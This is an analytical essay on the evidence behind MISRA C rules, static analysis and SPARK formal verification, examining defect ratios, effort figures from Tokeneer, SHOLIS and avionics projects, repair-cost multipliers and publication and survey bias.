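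A MISRA C violation was never meant to be a defect. This is a good reply to the claim that most violations are false alarms, but it also weakens any claim that a low violation count means few defects. If the benefit of the rules lies in easier reviews, the evidence should be faster reviews or reviews that catch more defects. Neither Hatton nor the NXP studies measured these, and Bagnara and colleagues give no figures for them.

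Hatton's calculation is relevant to projects that start complying with the rules late. Programmers who follow the rules from the first day have few violations to correct later, and so little chance of adding faults by correcting them. Bagnara and colleagues agree that compliance brings the most benefit in that case, but they write that projects often start far too late and face a backlog.

They suggest that projects without a MISRA requirement, which they say are the vast majority, adopt the rules in groups. They would start with 41 guidelines on misuse of the language, the compiler and the libraries, where a breach can leave the program without a defined meaning. This is close to Hatton's advice to be selective, though he would require a measured link to failure before enforcing a rule, while their grouping relies on expert judgement. But they insist that a project that leaves out whole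 groups of guidelines cannot call itself compliant. A buyer who demands full compliance may therefore keep the supplier from following Boogerd and Moonen's recommendation to choose rules by their record.

The rules have also changed since these studies. The 2012 edition added fuller explanations, and MathWorks' *MISRA Is Now Better and Easier to Implement with Polyspace Tools* says that it removed a 2004 restriction on pointer arithmetic. The NXP evidence suggests this was sensible, since only 3 or 4 percent of that rule's violations were on lines changed in a fix. MathWorks sells a checker, and it gives no defect count with its description of the improvements. The Hatton and NXP results are therefore a fair test of the 2004 edition but only a rough guide to later editions.

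### Tracing the large percentages

Much larger benefits appear in articles about static analysis in general. In *Integrate Static Analysis Into a Software Development Process*, published in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Walter Schilling and Mansoor Alam of the University of Toledo write that static analysis reduces defects "by a factor of six", detects 60 percent of the failures that occur after release, and can remove more than 91 percent of errors.

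Their endnotes point to three quite different kinds of source:

| Claim | Source in the endnotes |
|---|---|
| Sixfold reduction in defects | A 2004 conference paper by Xiao and Pham on extending a static analysis tool |
| 60 percent of failures after release | A 2002 technical report by QA Systems on a large Java project |
| 91 percent of errors | A 1999 magazine column by Robert Glass, "Inspections--some surprise findings" |

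"Inspection" normally means people reading code together, so the 91 percent was probably a result for human reviewers. If so, citing it for tools reverses its meaning, because it supports the human review that tools are supposed to supplement or replace. The 60 percent comes from a software quality company and concerns Java, which lacks C's pointers and most of its undefined behaviour. None of the three titles mentions MISRA C. Schilling and Alam were academics with no tool to sell, so commercial interest doesn't explain the slip, which could easily happen to anyone who collects percentages from other people's summaries.

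Schilling and Alam are more cautious in the rest of their article. They say that removing a harmless warning can introduce a real failure, and that many teams with old code gave up after a tool's first run produced 100,000 warnings or more.

A white paper from Programming Research, which sold the checker used in both NXP studies, came closer to measuring the link. According to Boogerd and Moonen, Wojciech Basalaj ranked 18 projects by the tool's warnings and by known faults, and in 2006 he reported 12 types of warning for which the rankings agreed. But he had reportedly started with nearly 900 types and left out those for which projects with more warnings tended to have fewer faults. If 900 warning types unrelated to faults each had a one in 20 chance of passing the test, about 45 would pass by luck. Some types probably never occurred in the 18 projects, which would lower that number, but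 12 successes out of nearly 900 still give little reason to enforce the other types.

Some published claims come without figures. Dr. Dobb's also printed an account by a firm that had built its own rule checker and said it had "achieved significant code-quality improvements" on every project. In the next sentence, the firm said it planned to analyse the effects on code quality. McElroy (2012), writing in *Code Quality* for the tool seller LDRA, said that static analysis guarantees neither safety nor security, but that you would be "crazy to ignore it". He gave no defect figures.

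### Bug finders

Reports from bug finders are more likely to be actual defects than MISRA violations are, because bug finders are designed to avoid false alarms. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023) describes a trial of one such tool, CodeQL, on open-source embedded software. CodeQL reported 772 errors and 2,286 warnings, and manual analysis found 709 defects, 535 of which affected security. That is about one defect for every four reports, compared with Hatton's one in 36 for the 2004 rules.

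The two ratios are not strictly comparable. The CodeQL researchers judged each report by reading the code, whereas Hatton estimated the number of real faults from earlier data. A bug finder also achieves its ratio by omitting doubtful cases. Still, for a team that only wants to remove faults from existing code, checking four reports per defect is a much better use of time than checking 36.

### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

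The best independent figures on the cost of such tools come from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, studied 35 projects: five in avionics, 16 in business intelligence and 14 in design automation. All the teams used the institute's Team Software Process, which requires engineers to record their hours and every defect they find and fix, so the researchers could compare how long it took to remove a defect at different stages.

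Quality improved with the tools in all three organisations, "though modestly". Total effort fell in two of them and rose in the third, although removing defects with the tool there still took less effort than fixing them during system test. These results fall far short of a sixfold reduction but are more believable, partly because one is unfavourable. The study covered general analysis tools and one that enforces style rules for C#, so it is not direct evidence about MISRA C.

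All 35 projects used at least one tool, so the comparison was probably not between teams with tools and teams without them. The institute had a model that predicts effort and defects from a team's own past data, and the figures for working without the tool most likely came from removing the tool's step from a calculation like that. If so, they depend on the model's assumptions about what reviewers and testers would have caught instead.

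Nichols and colleagues also found some evidence that using the tools could "crowd out" other ways of removing defects. An engineer who expects a tool to check the code may review it less carefully. If that happened, a model that simply removed the tool would still include the weaker reviews and exaggerate how much worse the team would do without it. The institute recommended running the tools after the other checks where practicable, but before system tests that need expensive equipment.

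The teams were unusual in logging every defect and hour. Their reviews had probably already removed many of the defects that a tool would catch, so a less disciplined team might gain more from the tool. Such a team might also be more tempted to let the tool replace its reviews.

### Recent work

Newer research has mostly taken the rules as given. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) evaluates AI-written programs by their violations of MISRA C++, the sister standard for C++. *MISRust* (2026) reviews each MISRA C++ guideline to derive a similar set for Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors by design. Some guidelines are redundant because Rust's compiler already enforces them or the language lacks the construct they address. The paper acknowledges that the sorting relied on the analysts' judgement and that it assumes the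 priorities behind MISRA C++ also suit Rust. Estimating how many defects these rules prevent would still require a test like the one at NXP, on Rust projects with good fault records.

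## How cost savings and verification effort are calculated

The Software Engineering Institute could estimate what a tool saved because its teams logged every hour. Few projects that use SPARK or MISRA C have published such a record. Claims about their savings usually rely on cruder measures, such as the number of lines a person produces in a day, the share of effort that each phase takes, or the rule of thumb that an error costs many times more to repair late than early. Most of these figures describe only one of the two totals needed to calculate a saving.

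### Tokeneer's 38 lines a day

Three people, all working part-time, spent 260 person-days on Tokeneer over the course of a year. Barnes and colleagues divide the effort by phase:

| Phase | Share of effort | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11% | 29 |
| Requirements | 10% | 26 |
| System specification | 12% | 31 |
| Design of the core | 15% | 39 |
| Code and proof of the core | 29% | 75 |
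| System test | 4% | 10 |
| Support software and integration | 16% | 42 |
| Acceptance | 3% | 8 |

Praxis evidently worked out the days from the rounded percentages, so system test may have taken anything from 9 to 12 days.

The published productivity of 38 lines a day is the core's 9,939 lines divided by 260 days. This understates how fast Praxis worked, because the 260 days include 42 spent on the support software, whose lines aren't counted. Dividing the core's lines by the other 218 days gives 46 lines a day, and dividing all 13,636 lines by all 260 days gives 52.

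Barnes and colleagues also report 203 lines a day "during coding". At that speed the core took about 49 days to write, which is less than a fifth of the project, so even instant coding could have saved no more than that. The remaining 26 days of the code and proof phase presumably went into proof and the checks around it. Both 203 and 38 lines a day are correct figures for the same work, because the first counts only coding time and the second counts the whole project.

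Which lines are counted affects the productivity figure as well as the defect density. If Praxis had counted Tokeneer's roughly 8,000 lines of SPARK contracts as code, reported productivity would have been 69 lines a day instead of 38.

Repeated code also raises the figure, as Spinellis noted in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*. His main example, the log file names written out one by one, adds less than 0.1 lines a day. He also objected to a 21-line function that does the work of one modulo division, but 10 of those lines are comments, which Praxis had not counted. If a tenth of the core were avoidable repetition, the figure would fall from 38 to 34 lines a day. Spinellis read only two source files, one of them very short, which is too little to tell whether the true share is higher or lower.

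### The missing tests and the NSA's average

The 4 percent for system test needs the largest correction. In a footnote, Barnes and colleagues call it "extremely low" even by Praxis's standards. They explain that a more representative figure would include the work of SPRE, the outside tester, which also built the test environment. On other Praxis projects, system test normally took 25 percent of the effort. If the other 249.6 days stay as they are and testing takes a quarter of the new total, the project needs

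249.6 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 333 person-days

and productivity falls to 9,939 ÷ 333, or about 30 lines a day. Each line then costs 28 percent more effort than the published figure implies. The paper's closing list of key statistics gives 260 days and 38 lines without the footnote.

The NSA's internal average was 7 to 8 lines a day, at about $70 a line. A rate of 38 lines a day is about five times that average, and 30 is about four times. Multiplying the two NSA figures gives $490 to $560 for a day of work. At that price, a line of Tokeneer would cost $13 to $15, or $16 to $19 with a normal amount of testing.

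The two figures in this comparison cover different work. An agency's average takes in projects of many sizes, and large programs usually cost more per line than small ones. Tokeneer's core is small, and SPRE supplied its simulated devices and security requirements. The system already existed, so the team could consult its documents. Delivery and operational support were out of scope, and the NSA's evaluation was incomplete. Barnes and colleagues exclude the hours of SPRE and the NSA's reviewers from the 260 days. It is unclear whether the NSA counted lines the same way Praxis did.

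These omissions probably don't account for the whole gap. At 7.5 lines a day, the core would have taken about 1,325 days, so the omitted work would have to add roughly 1,000 days to the corrected 333. That would be a lot of simulator and review work for a program of this size. Some of the gain is probably real, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the method, the team or the small, well-understood problem.

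Barnes and colleagues also write that the cost per line is now lower than with traditional object-oriented methods. They cite a magazine article about the Team Software Process and an experiment that James Widmaier, one of their co-authors, had helped to report. Both publications date from 2002, before Praxis finished Tokeneer. The 2006 paper gives no cost per line for either method.

Without prices, people could disagree widely about cost. On the Secure Coding mailing list in 2006, one contributor wrote that provably correct code costs about $20,000 a line, and that the cost grows faster than the program. Another replied that formal methods were cheaper in practice, citing Tokeneer. At $20,000 a line, Tokeneer's core would have cost almost $200 million, whereas 260 days at the rate implied by the NSA's average cost less than $150,000. The two contributors were probably talking about different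 products. The first seems to have meant a proof that a whole program is correct, but Praxis had proved only chosen properties of Tokeneer, with the overflow checks switched off.

### Proof against testing on SHOLIS

Effort figures are more informative when a project also records what each activity found. Praxis did this on SHOLIS, a 19-person-year project to build a system that advises ships' crews on helicopter landings. The Ministry of Defence's interim standards required both formal methods and extensive testing, so King and colleagues could compare the two on the same software.

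The team turned more than 4,000 statements of requirements into a specification of about 300 pages in Z and English. Two engineers then carried out about 150 proofs on the specification and design, filling 500 pages. Most were precondition proofs, in which the engineer works out exactly when an operation is defined and compares this with what the specifier intended. This reveals missing cases and contradictions, such as a specification that requires an operation to increase a value already at its upper limit.

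The SPARK tools generated about 9,000 verification conditions after coding. Roughly 3,100 concerned functional and safety properties, and the other 5,900 concerned run-time errors. The tools proved 6,800 of the 9,000 automatically. Engineers dealt with nearly all the rest using an interactive proof tool.

King and his co-authors published the results by phase in an earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Verification* (1999). The last column below is each activity's share of the faults divided by its share of the effort, so an activity that scores 1 found faults at the project's average rate.

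| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification and design | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Unit testing, which checks each routine on its own, found as many faults as the Z proofs but took ten times the effort. The 1999 paper also counted clerical errors, which the 2000 paper left out. Under both definitions, Z proof ranked first and system validation second for faults found per unit of effort. The lower ranks are less stable. *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* (Ladkin, 2016), a mailing-list post, quotes a summary of the 2000 results that puts integration testing ahead of code proof and acceptance testing ahead of unit testing. Integration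 and acceptance testing found only a handful of faults each, so one fault more or less could change their ranks.

Two teams had formally reviewed the Z specification before the proofs began, so proof did not have the advantage of coming first and finding the easy faults. While two engineers worked on the proofs, another team spent similar effort studying the same document to write about 300 pages of system tests. The proof work found 50 faults in the specification, and the test writers found four. This is the best comparison in the study because both groups had the same text at the same time. It still somewhat favors proof, because the test writers' main job was to produce tests that would find faults later, and system validation found more faults than any other verification activity.

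King and colleagues believe the engineers found so many because a proof forced them to understand the specification more deeply than a reviewer needs to. The engineers found some of the 50 by working out what an operation meant and noticing that it did the wrong thing, rather than through a failed proof.

The order of work favoured testing over code proof because substantial unit testing came before most of the code proofs. The proofs could find only the remaining faults, mainly unlikely overflows and similar errors. King and colleagues sampled some of the faults found in unit testing and confirmed that code proof would have caught them too. The tests also caught faults that proof could not, in two small but critical calculations that used fixed-point arithmetic. SPARK's proof model was too simple to reason about the rounding. A team that dropped unit testing based on the table would have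 had to find those faults some other way.

The 2.5 percent for Z proof does not include writing the Z specification, since Praxis would have done that anyway. A team that normally writes its specifications in English would need extra work to switch to Z. Counting the whole 5 percent for specification toward proof would lower the score from 6.4 to 2.1, about the same as system validation. That is too low, because any project needs some kind of specification, so the fair score for such a team lies between 2.1 and 6.4.

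The scores are averages, so they don't show what an extra day of either activity would have found. King and colleagues also concede that 330 faults from one project are too few to be conclusive. The main limitation is that SHOLIS did not save the cost of unit testing, because the team did both unit testing and proof. The study supports the idea that a later project could move effort from unit tests to proof, but it gives no total for a project that did so. Ladkin cautions that the project is old and that formal techniques have improved since. That probably favours code proof today, because better tools prove more conditions without help.

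### Replacing unit tests in avionics

Aircraft makers later dropped some unit tests. DO-178C, published in 2011, has a supplement, DO-333, that allows formal verification to replace certain kinds of testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), by Moy of AdaCore, Ledinot of Dassault, and colleagues from Airbus and two other organisations, describes what Airbus and Dassault-Aviation did. Both companies' examples use C, so they are evidence about proof rather than about SPARK.

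At Airbus, an engineer writes a contract for each C function instead of an informal description. The code is produced in a separate step, and a proof tool checks that it satisfies the contract. Airbus calls this unit proof, and it has replaced some of the testing for parts of the software on the A400M, A380 and A350. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that Airbus began to introduce such techniques in 2001.

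Replacing unit tests with proof also creates work. The proof concerns the source code, so Airbus has to analyse the compiler's output to make sure that the proved properties still hold in the compiled code. Engineers must justify every assumption behind a proof, check that the contracts cover every case, and review the code to find parts that can never run. Integration tests are still needed. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no figure.

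Dassault's example has numbers. Its flight control software for Falcon business jets comes from graphical models, which a tool turns into C. The engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not break certain assumptions in the code, such as the permitted range of a function's argument. They had previously done this by hand, at an estimated cost of one person-month for every release. With the new method, an expert spends about a person-month setting up the analysis, and other staff can then rerun it on later releases almost for free. Over n releases, the approximate totals are

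by hand: n person-months
by proof: 1 person-month

so the first release saves nothing and each later one saves about a month. A substantial change to the algorithms can require the expert to return, which would reduce the gain. The comparison is also with manual reasoning, because Dassault had never done this particular check by testing. Moy and Ledinot point this out themselves and decline to compare the cost with past testing.

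By 2018 verification made up about 70 percent of Airbus's avionics software costs and the share was still growing, according to the Airbus paper *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues. They write that formal techniques had so far had a limited impact on industrial efficiency. Designs were still informal, so engineers spent much of their effort preparing inputs for the proof tools, and the tools did not work together. This seems to conflict with the 2013 description of unit proof as cost-effective, but both can be true if unit proof saved money on only a few projects.

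To obtain larger savings, Airbus created formal languages for its designs, along with compilers that generate test programs and contracts from them. Brahmi and colleagues report that the company had not met its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. They had no definite productivity measurements yet from two medium-sized projects but were "very confident" of reaching 50 percent. Their best evidence came from a small example, in which tools generated about 80 percent of the design, code and unit verification data. They also report that proof can verify about 90 percent of the code, and that about 90 percent of the proofs run automatically once an engineer has supplied the facts needed for loops. The remaining 10 percent could easily take most of the time, so neither figure can be converted directly into hours of work.

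In the Airbus account, a checker limits the C that programmers may use, which makes the proof tools succeed automatically more often. A rule can therefore be useful for proof even if breaking it would never have caused a fault. MISRA studies have not measured this benefit.

### A percentage of what?

How much a 50 or 75 percent cut in verification saves overall depends on verification's share of the total cost. The National Academies' *Adopt a Strategic Approach to Software Assurance* puts all assurance work, including testing and inspection, at 30 to 50 percent of the cost of most software projects. This range is loose, since its footnotes cite one source that gives 50 to 75 percent for commercial development and another that gives 20 to 30 percent for planning and running tests, not counting repairs.

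| Source | Share of the total | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | 4% | Praxis's own system test on Tokeneer |
| Barnes and colleagues | 25% | System test on other Praxis projects |
| King | 37% | All testing on SHOLIS |
| King | 43.5% | All testing and proof on SHOLIS |
| National Academies | 30 to 50% | Assurance on most software projects |
| Brahmi and colleagues | about 70% | Verification of Airbus avionics |
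| Moy and Ledinot | up to 87.5% | Verification of avionics, at seven times the cost of other work |

The 80 percent saving on tests attributed to Lockheed's C-130J would cut total project cost by 20 percent if testing took the share of cost in one Praxis figure, and by 70 percent if it took the share at the top of the avionics range. Applying a percentage saving from aircraft to ordinary software therefore overstates the saving, even if the original claim was right. Testing aircraft software is expensive partly because of the certification rules, and a company that doesn't follow those rules cannot save money by meeting them more cheaply.

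### The cost of a late repair

Most sellers have no effort tables and argue from the price of repairs. The calculation is

saving = faults caught early × (late repair cost − early repair cost) − cost of catching them

GrammaTech, which makes the checker CodeSonar, tells buyers in *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments* (2023) that "the earlier a defect is found, the cheaper it is to fix" and presents this as a major advantage of automated analysis. Supporters of formal methods make the same argument about specifications. They say that errors in requirements are common and that the method pays for itself because proof exposes them before anyone has written code.

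The calculated saving depends almost entirely on the multiplier, the ratio of late to early repair effort. The Z proofs on SHOLIS took 2.5 percent of 19 person-years, or about 800 hours if a year has 1,700, and found 50 faults in the specification. King and colleagues say that repairing faults found this way took little effort. If each repair took two hours, all 50 took 100 hours. With a multiplier of 100, the same repairs would have taken 10,000 hours later, and the proofs would have saved more than five person-years. With a multiplier of 5, late repairs would have taken 500 hours, 400 more than early ones, so the proofs would have taken twice as many hours as they saved. The proofs break even at a multiplier of about 9.

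The figure of 100 goes back to Barry Boehm, a software engineer who collected data from large projects at companies such as IBM, GTE and TRW in the 1970s. He and Victor Basili wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that the ratio was closer to 5 for small, non-critical systems, and that a good architecture could reduce it for large critical ones.

Another popular version, attributed to IBM's Systems Sciences Institute, puts the relative cost at 1 in design, 6.5 in coding, 15 in testing and as much as 100 in maintenance. Laurent Bossavit, a software consultant, traced it as far as 1981 course notes for an IBM training programme but found no published data behind the numbers.

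*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), by Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, is the largest direct test of the belief that issues take much longer to resolve if they survive into later phases. Nichols also led the Software Engineering Institute's study of analysis tools. The researchers examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose teams recorded when each issue arose, when they removed it and how long it took to fix. They found no consistent or substantial increase in resolution time, and suggested that the effect may have been limited to older projects or may occur only in certain kinds of project.

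That result weakens the case for a general multiplier, but it doesn't settle whether one applies to aircraft or cars. The teams followed the same disciplined process as those in the tools study, which probably kept designs clean and repairs cheap. Development records also contain little information about faults that customers find years later, when a manufacturer may have to repeat certification tests or recall vehicles.

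Some of the apparent increase can come from the arithmetic alone. Suppose a test phase takes 100 days to prepare and run, and each repair takes one day. If the tests find 100 faults, the phase takes 200 days, or 2 days per fault. If they find 10, it takes 110 days, or 11 days per fault. The repairs are no harder in the second case, but the 100 fixed days are divided among fewer faults. Late phases usually find fewer faults than earlier ones, so the cost per fault can rise even when the cost of each repair stays flat. For the same reason, a method that delivers cleaner code to the testers will make the cost per fault look worse.

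SHOLIS gives a rough upper limit, for one project, on how much longer a fault takes to repair at system validation than earlier. System validation found about 70 faults and took 1.8 person-years, or about 44 hours per fault. If the team counted repair time under the phase that found the fault, and an early repair took two hours, the average repair at system validation took at most 22 times as long, even if writing and running the tests took no time. The tests certainly took a large part of those hours, so the true ratio was probably well below 22. King and colleagues nevertheless write that the cost of correction rises rapidly with time, without offering a measurement.

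The National Academies' committee more carefully writes that faults found by late testing "may have become very expensive to repair", and gives no multiplier. If a fault lies in the design of an interface, every component that uses the interface may need to change, and a fault in the architecture can cost even more to repair. By this reasoning, repairs become expensive when other work depends on the fault.

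This is a problem for arguments that apply the multiplier to SPARK's basic checks or to MISRA C. A missing initial value or a misplaced assignment usually sits in a single function and takes minutes to change at any stage. Finding it can take much longer, as with the alert function that took Lockheed a week to diagnose by testing. An early warning therefore saves the time spent on diagnosis, plus any tests that the team would otherwise have to repeat. The large multipliers come mainly from mistakes in requirements and design, which a coding rule cannot catch. It is more reasonable to apply them to formal specification, provided that the proofs find enough such mistakes to cover their cost.

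### Costs outside the tables

Tokeneer's table has no line for training. Barnes and colleagues warn that the learning curve is steep for many organisations, and recommend good training and continuing mentoring. They say that a customer can learn to read Z in a few days but that writing it professionally takes longer. Official evaluators would need to read both Z and SPARK, and the exercise did not estimate the cost of teaching them. On SHOLIS, learning took only 1 percent of the effort, about ten person-weeks, but all four engineers who did the proofs already had years of experience with formal methods.

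Person-days also exclude licences and computers. The SHOLIS engineers thought the fastest workstations were well worth buying because the automatic prover needed so much computing time. Airbus's costs were much higher, since it developed its own design languages, compilers and process tools. The 50 percent saving that Brahmi and colleagues hope for covers only the design and unit verification phases of two projects, so it leaves out the cost of developing those tools. If the tools cost as much as five projects save, for example, the company would start to gain only with the sixth project.

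Requirements, specification and design took 37 percent of the effort on the Tokeneer project, more than code and proof together. A project that skips such formal documents saves that effort at first but may need more testing later, so projects can't be compared on testing or specification effort alone.

The least documented cost is that of later changes. King and colleagues wrote in 2000 that it was too early for evidence about maintaining SHOLIS, and one developer expected the structure of the design to matter more than the proofs. Dassault's figures suggest that repeating proofs can take little effort while changes to a program are small. But Lusty had to rebuild much of the C-130J proof by hand after the maintainers had left the SPARK subset. Long-term savings from proof may therefore depend on later programmers keeping to the restrictions, which can't be judged from figures for the first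 version.

### What recent adopters report

NVIDIA is the best-known recent adopter of SPARK. After a trial in 2018, it began moving security-critical firmware from C to SPARK, and AdaCore published NVIDIA's account as a case study. NVIDIA's engineers argue that testing is a poor way to establish security and that proof can rule out whole classes of fault. They also report that the SPARK code runs about as fast as the C it replaced, which removes a common objection to the language. These are sensible reasons to adopt SPARK, but neither is a measured saving.

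An article in Military Embedded Systems presents replacing unit tests as a major benefit of SPARK and cites the experience at Airbus and Dassault. The citation supports the article's point that combining proof and review can meet the certification requirements, but it is not evidence of how much SPARK saves. Brahmi and colleagues write that they did not consider SPARK because their products contain no Ada.

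Of these accounts, only Dassault's gives a gain for a completed change, estimated at one person-month per release. Airbus gives a target and a forecast, and admits that the target was not yet achievable.

An easy improvement would be to publish figures for both implementation and proof. *please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks researchers who use AI systems to write and prove code to report how much the implementation and the proof each took, and the ratio between them. A rough version of this ratio can be calculated for older projects. On SHOLIS, code proof took 4 percent of the effort, against 17.5 percent for detailed design, coding and informal testing, a ratio of 0.23. Unit testing took 1.4 times as much effort as detailed design, coding and informal testing. On Tokeneer, the ratio was about 0.5 if the 26 days left over from coding all went into proof.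 The SHOLIS ratio would have been higher if Praxis had proved the functional behaviour of all the code, but it did so only for the safety-critical parts and proved just the absence of run-time errors elsewhere.

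## Which projects get reported

Even a correct cost or defect figure describes only the project it came from. Readers use these figures to guess what the next project will achieve, but that works only if the reported projects resemble the unreported ones. Before a project yields a published figure, a team has to choose SPARK or MISRA C, usually for a task that suits it, and finish the work. The customer has to allow publication, and someone has to consider the result worth writing up. Disappointing projects can drop out at any of these steps.

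### The best of twenty

Suppose 20 firms each build a program by a method that has no effect on defects. Their defect densities will still differ, because teams and tasks differ. If the median is 1 defect per KLOC and each standard deviation multiplies or divides the density by three, about two thirds of the projects will fall between 0.33 and 3. The best and worst of the 20 would then differ by a factor of about 60. This is plausible, since the anomaly rates of the C programs in German's article differed by a factor of 40.

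A project that lies z standard deviations from the middle has a density of 3ᶻ. The best of 20 lies about 1.87 standard deviations below the middle on average, so its density is typically

3^(−1.87) ≈ 0.13

or nearly eight times better than the norm, though the method did nothing. Nine times out of ten, the best project will land somewhere between 0.05 and 0.30.

Reporting only the single best project is an extreme case, but milder habits also distort the picture. The table gives the density of the middle project among those published:

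| Projects published | Typical density | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1.0 | None |
| The better half | 0.48 | Twofold |
| The best five | 0.29 | 3.5-fold |
| The best one | 0.13 | Eightfold |

Published figures can favour successful projects even if every figure is accurate, because firms whose projects went badly can choose not to publish. A reader who sees one excellent figure can't tell whether it came from the only project or from one of 20. Small programs make the problem worse, because they often have a defect count of zero by chance alone.

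### Suitable tasks and finished projects

Teams don't pick their methods at random. *Formal Methods*, by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, reports a survey of 62 industrial projects that had used mathematical techniques. About 40 percent of respondents said their team had considerable previous experience of the techniques, and 45 percent said it had some. A few mixed teams were counted more than once.

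Teams also apply a method only to the parts of a system where it fits. The developers of two driverless rail lines in Paris used the B method, which derives code from a mathematical model in proved steps, for only the safety-critical third of each system. Engineers on the storm barrier that protects Rotterdam modelled the subsystem that decides when to close the gates, but judged that proving each design step would not be feasible for a system of that size. These are sensible decisions, but the results provide little evidence about the other parts. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) that the approach used on one of the Paris lines suits software built from discrete logic but not continuous calculation.

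Reported effort can look lower when it covers only the easier tasks, as happened at Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker. It worked with the research institute SRI to prove the microcode of a processor, the low-level steps that carry out each instruction. The work took more than 300 hours per instruction, partly because the team was learning the tool. On the next processor the effort per instruction fell by almost a factor of ten, but only for the 54 of 80 instructions that the team proved. The techniques broke down on more complex ones. If the 54 took 35 hours each and the other 26 would have taken 300, the average over all 80 would be 121 hours, a reduction of 2.5 times instead of nearly nine. Woodcock and colleagues report both the reduction and the techniques' limits, but a sales brochure could leave out the limits.

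Before these proofs, Rockwell Collins had tried to specify a small real-time operating system in a notation called RAISE. The project failed because the notation was too complex and the available tools could check syntax and types but not help with proofs. Steven Miller reported this failure in a 1998 account of the company's projects, after the later proofs had succeeded. A company that gave up after such a failure would have had little reason to publish it.

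Accounts of SPARK projects that ended badly are hard to find. The best-documented move away from SPARK is the C-130J, whose maintainers let the mission computer software drift out of the SPARK subset. Lusty mentioned this in passing on a mailing list, but Huang and colleagues leave it out of their long description of the aircraft's software. For MISRA C, the evidence of abandonment is Schilling and Alam's remark about teams that gave up on static analysis after a first run. Nobody seems to have published what those teams spent or how their code turned out.

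### Permission, and the choice of what to write up

Contracts or secrecy rules often stop firms that build critical software from publishing. Woodcock and colleagues note that evidence on the costs of commercial projects may not be publicly accessible. They write that the paper on Tokeneer, a project its customer had commissioned as a demonstration, was "eventually cleared for publication". Clearance is presumably harder to get for an ordinary product, especially one with embarrassing faults.

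Suppliers then choose which results to put forward. Praxis's best-known defect density comes from its smallest published project, Tokeneer, at about 10,000 lines. iFACTS, a SPARK system that helps British air-traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft, is far larger, at 250,000 lines. More than 140 engineers worked on it, and controllers have used it since 2011. Huang and colleagues' review reports that the tools proved 98.76 percent of its verification conditions automatically and that airspace capacity rose by 15 percent on average, but gives no defect density.

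The defect count for iFACTS would be more informative than all the other figures in the series. At 0.1 defects per KLOC, iFACTS would have 25 known defects, enough to narrow the rate to between about 0.06 and 0.15. People have also used the system every day for years, so defects have had time to appear. The operator may well have the count in its records. The 15 percent figure is evidence that the controllers had a useful tool, but a program with many defects can also be useful.

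Praxis also published no figures for some other projects. Chapman's 2005 slides list more recent work after the table of five projects, including monitoring systems for jet engines and aircraft, but give no size or defect density for any of it. Some of these projects may have been unfinished. In 2011 Barnes cited a system of about 150,000 lines of SPARK to show that the method works at scale, but gave no defect count.

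### Who answers a survey

Surveys could correct for this if they reached the projects that nobody wrote up. Woodcock and colleagues tried harder than most. They sent an open invitation to as many communities as they could, and between November 2007 and December 2008 people who had worked on the projects supplied the data for 56 of the 62. The remaining six came from the literature. The results look very favourable:

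| Effect of formal techniques | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

The last column combines projects that reported no effect on cost with projects that had no data. Elsewhere Woodcock and colleagues write that only half the contributions reported the cost consequences at all. Since 44 percent reported a change in cost, only around 6 percent can have reported no effect, and most of the 56 percent in the last column had no data. The 37 percent is about 23 projects whose participants believed they had saved money, compared with four whose participants believed they had lost it.

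Such a ratio depends heavily on who replies. If people whose projects saved money were five or six times as likely to reply as people whose projects lost it, the two groups would actually be the same size. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that people who saw no value in formal methods are probably under-represented. The replies also suggest this, since no respondent disagreed that the project had been a success and none ruled out using a similar method again. If one in ten such projects failed and the survey had drawn 62 at random, the chance of finding no failures would be about one in 700, so either failures are much rarer than that or the survey missed them.

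The answers are also opinions, mostly from people who had done the work. One respondent thought that maintenance costs had presumably fallen drastically, but admitted that this judgement was "based only on hypothetically assumed fault rates" for conventional software. Anthony Hall, one of the contributors who agreed to be named, helped create Praxis's method. He knew his projects well, but was unlikely to criticise them harshly.

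*Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, reviews the same 62 projects and describes getting from a first use of formal methods to a second as a challenge. But three quarters of respondents said they would use a similar method again, and the rest said they possibly would. The engineers who answer a questionnaire may not be the managers who decide whether to use the method again.

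Other surveys chose their cases more directly. A 1993 report for the US Naval Research Laboratory covered 12 projects that its writers believed were "representative of industrial-grade projects", but this was their judgement rather than the result of a sampling method. In *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), ter Beek and colleagues set out to gather successful applications and testimonies from industry to make a case for the field. Such a collection can show where formal methods have worked, but not how often they work.

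### What a review of deployed systems leaves out

Huang and colleagues include only systems that have been both formally verified and deployed. This excludes projects whose proofs were too expensive to finish and projects that the customer cancelled. The rule is reasonable, because they wanted to learn from software in real use, but it makes the success rate within the review 100 percent by definition.

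*New preprint* (Meyer, 2025) reports a survey that began with a questionnaire, because many verified industrial systems never appear in the scholarly literature. The replies covered 20 systems, 10 of them relevant. Following references and suggestions from there turned up 65 candidates, and the final number was 32. A shorter version of the paper describes 11 of these in detail. The survey counts a system as deployed if it is publicly available on the web, which is a fairly generous definition. One of the 32, a social network built for a charity, was a prototype with no users.

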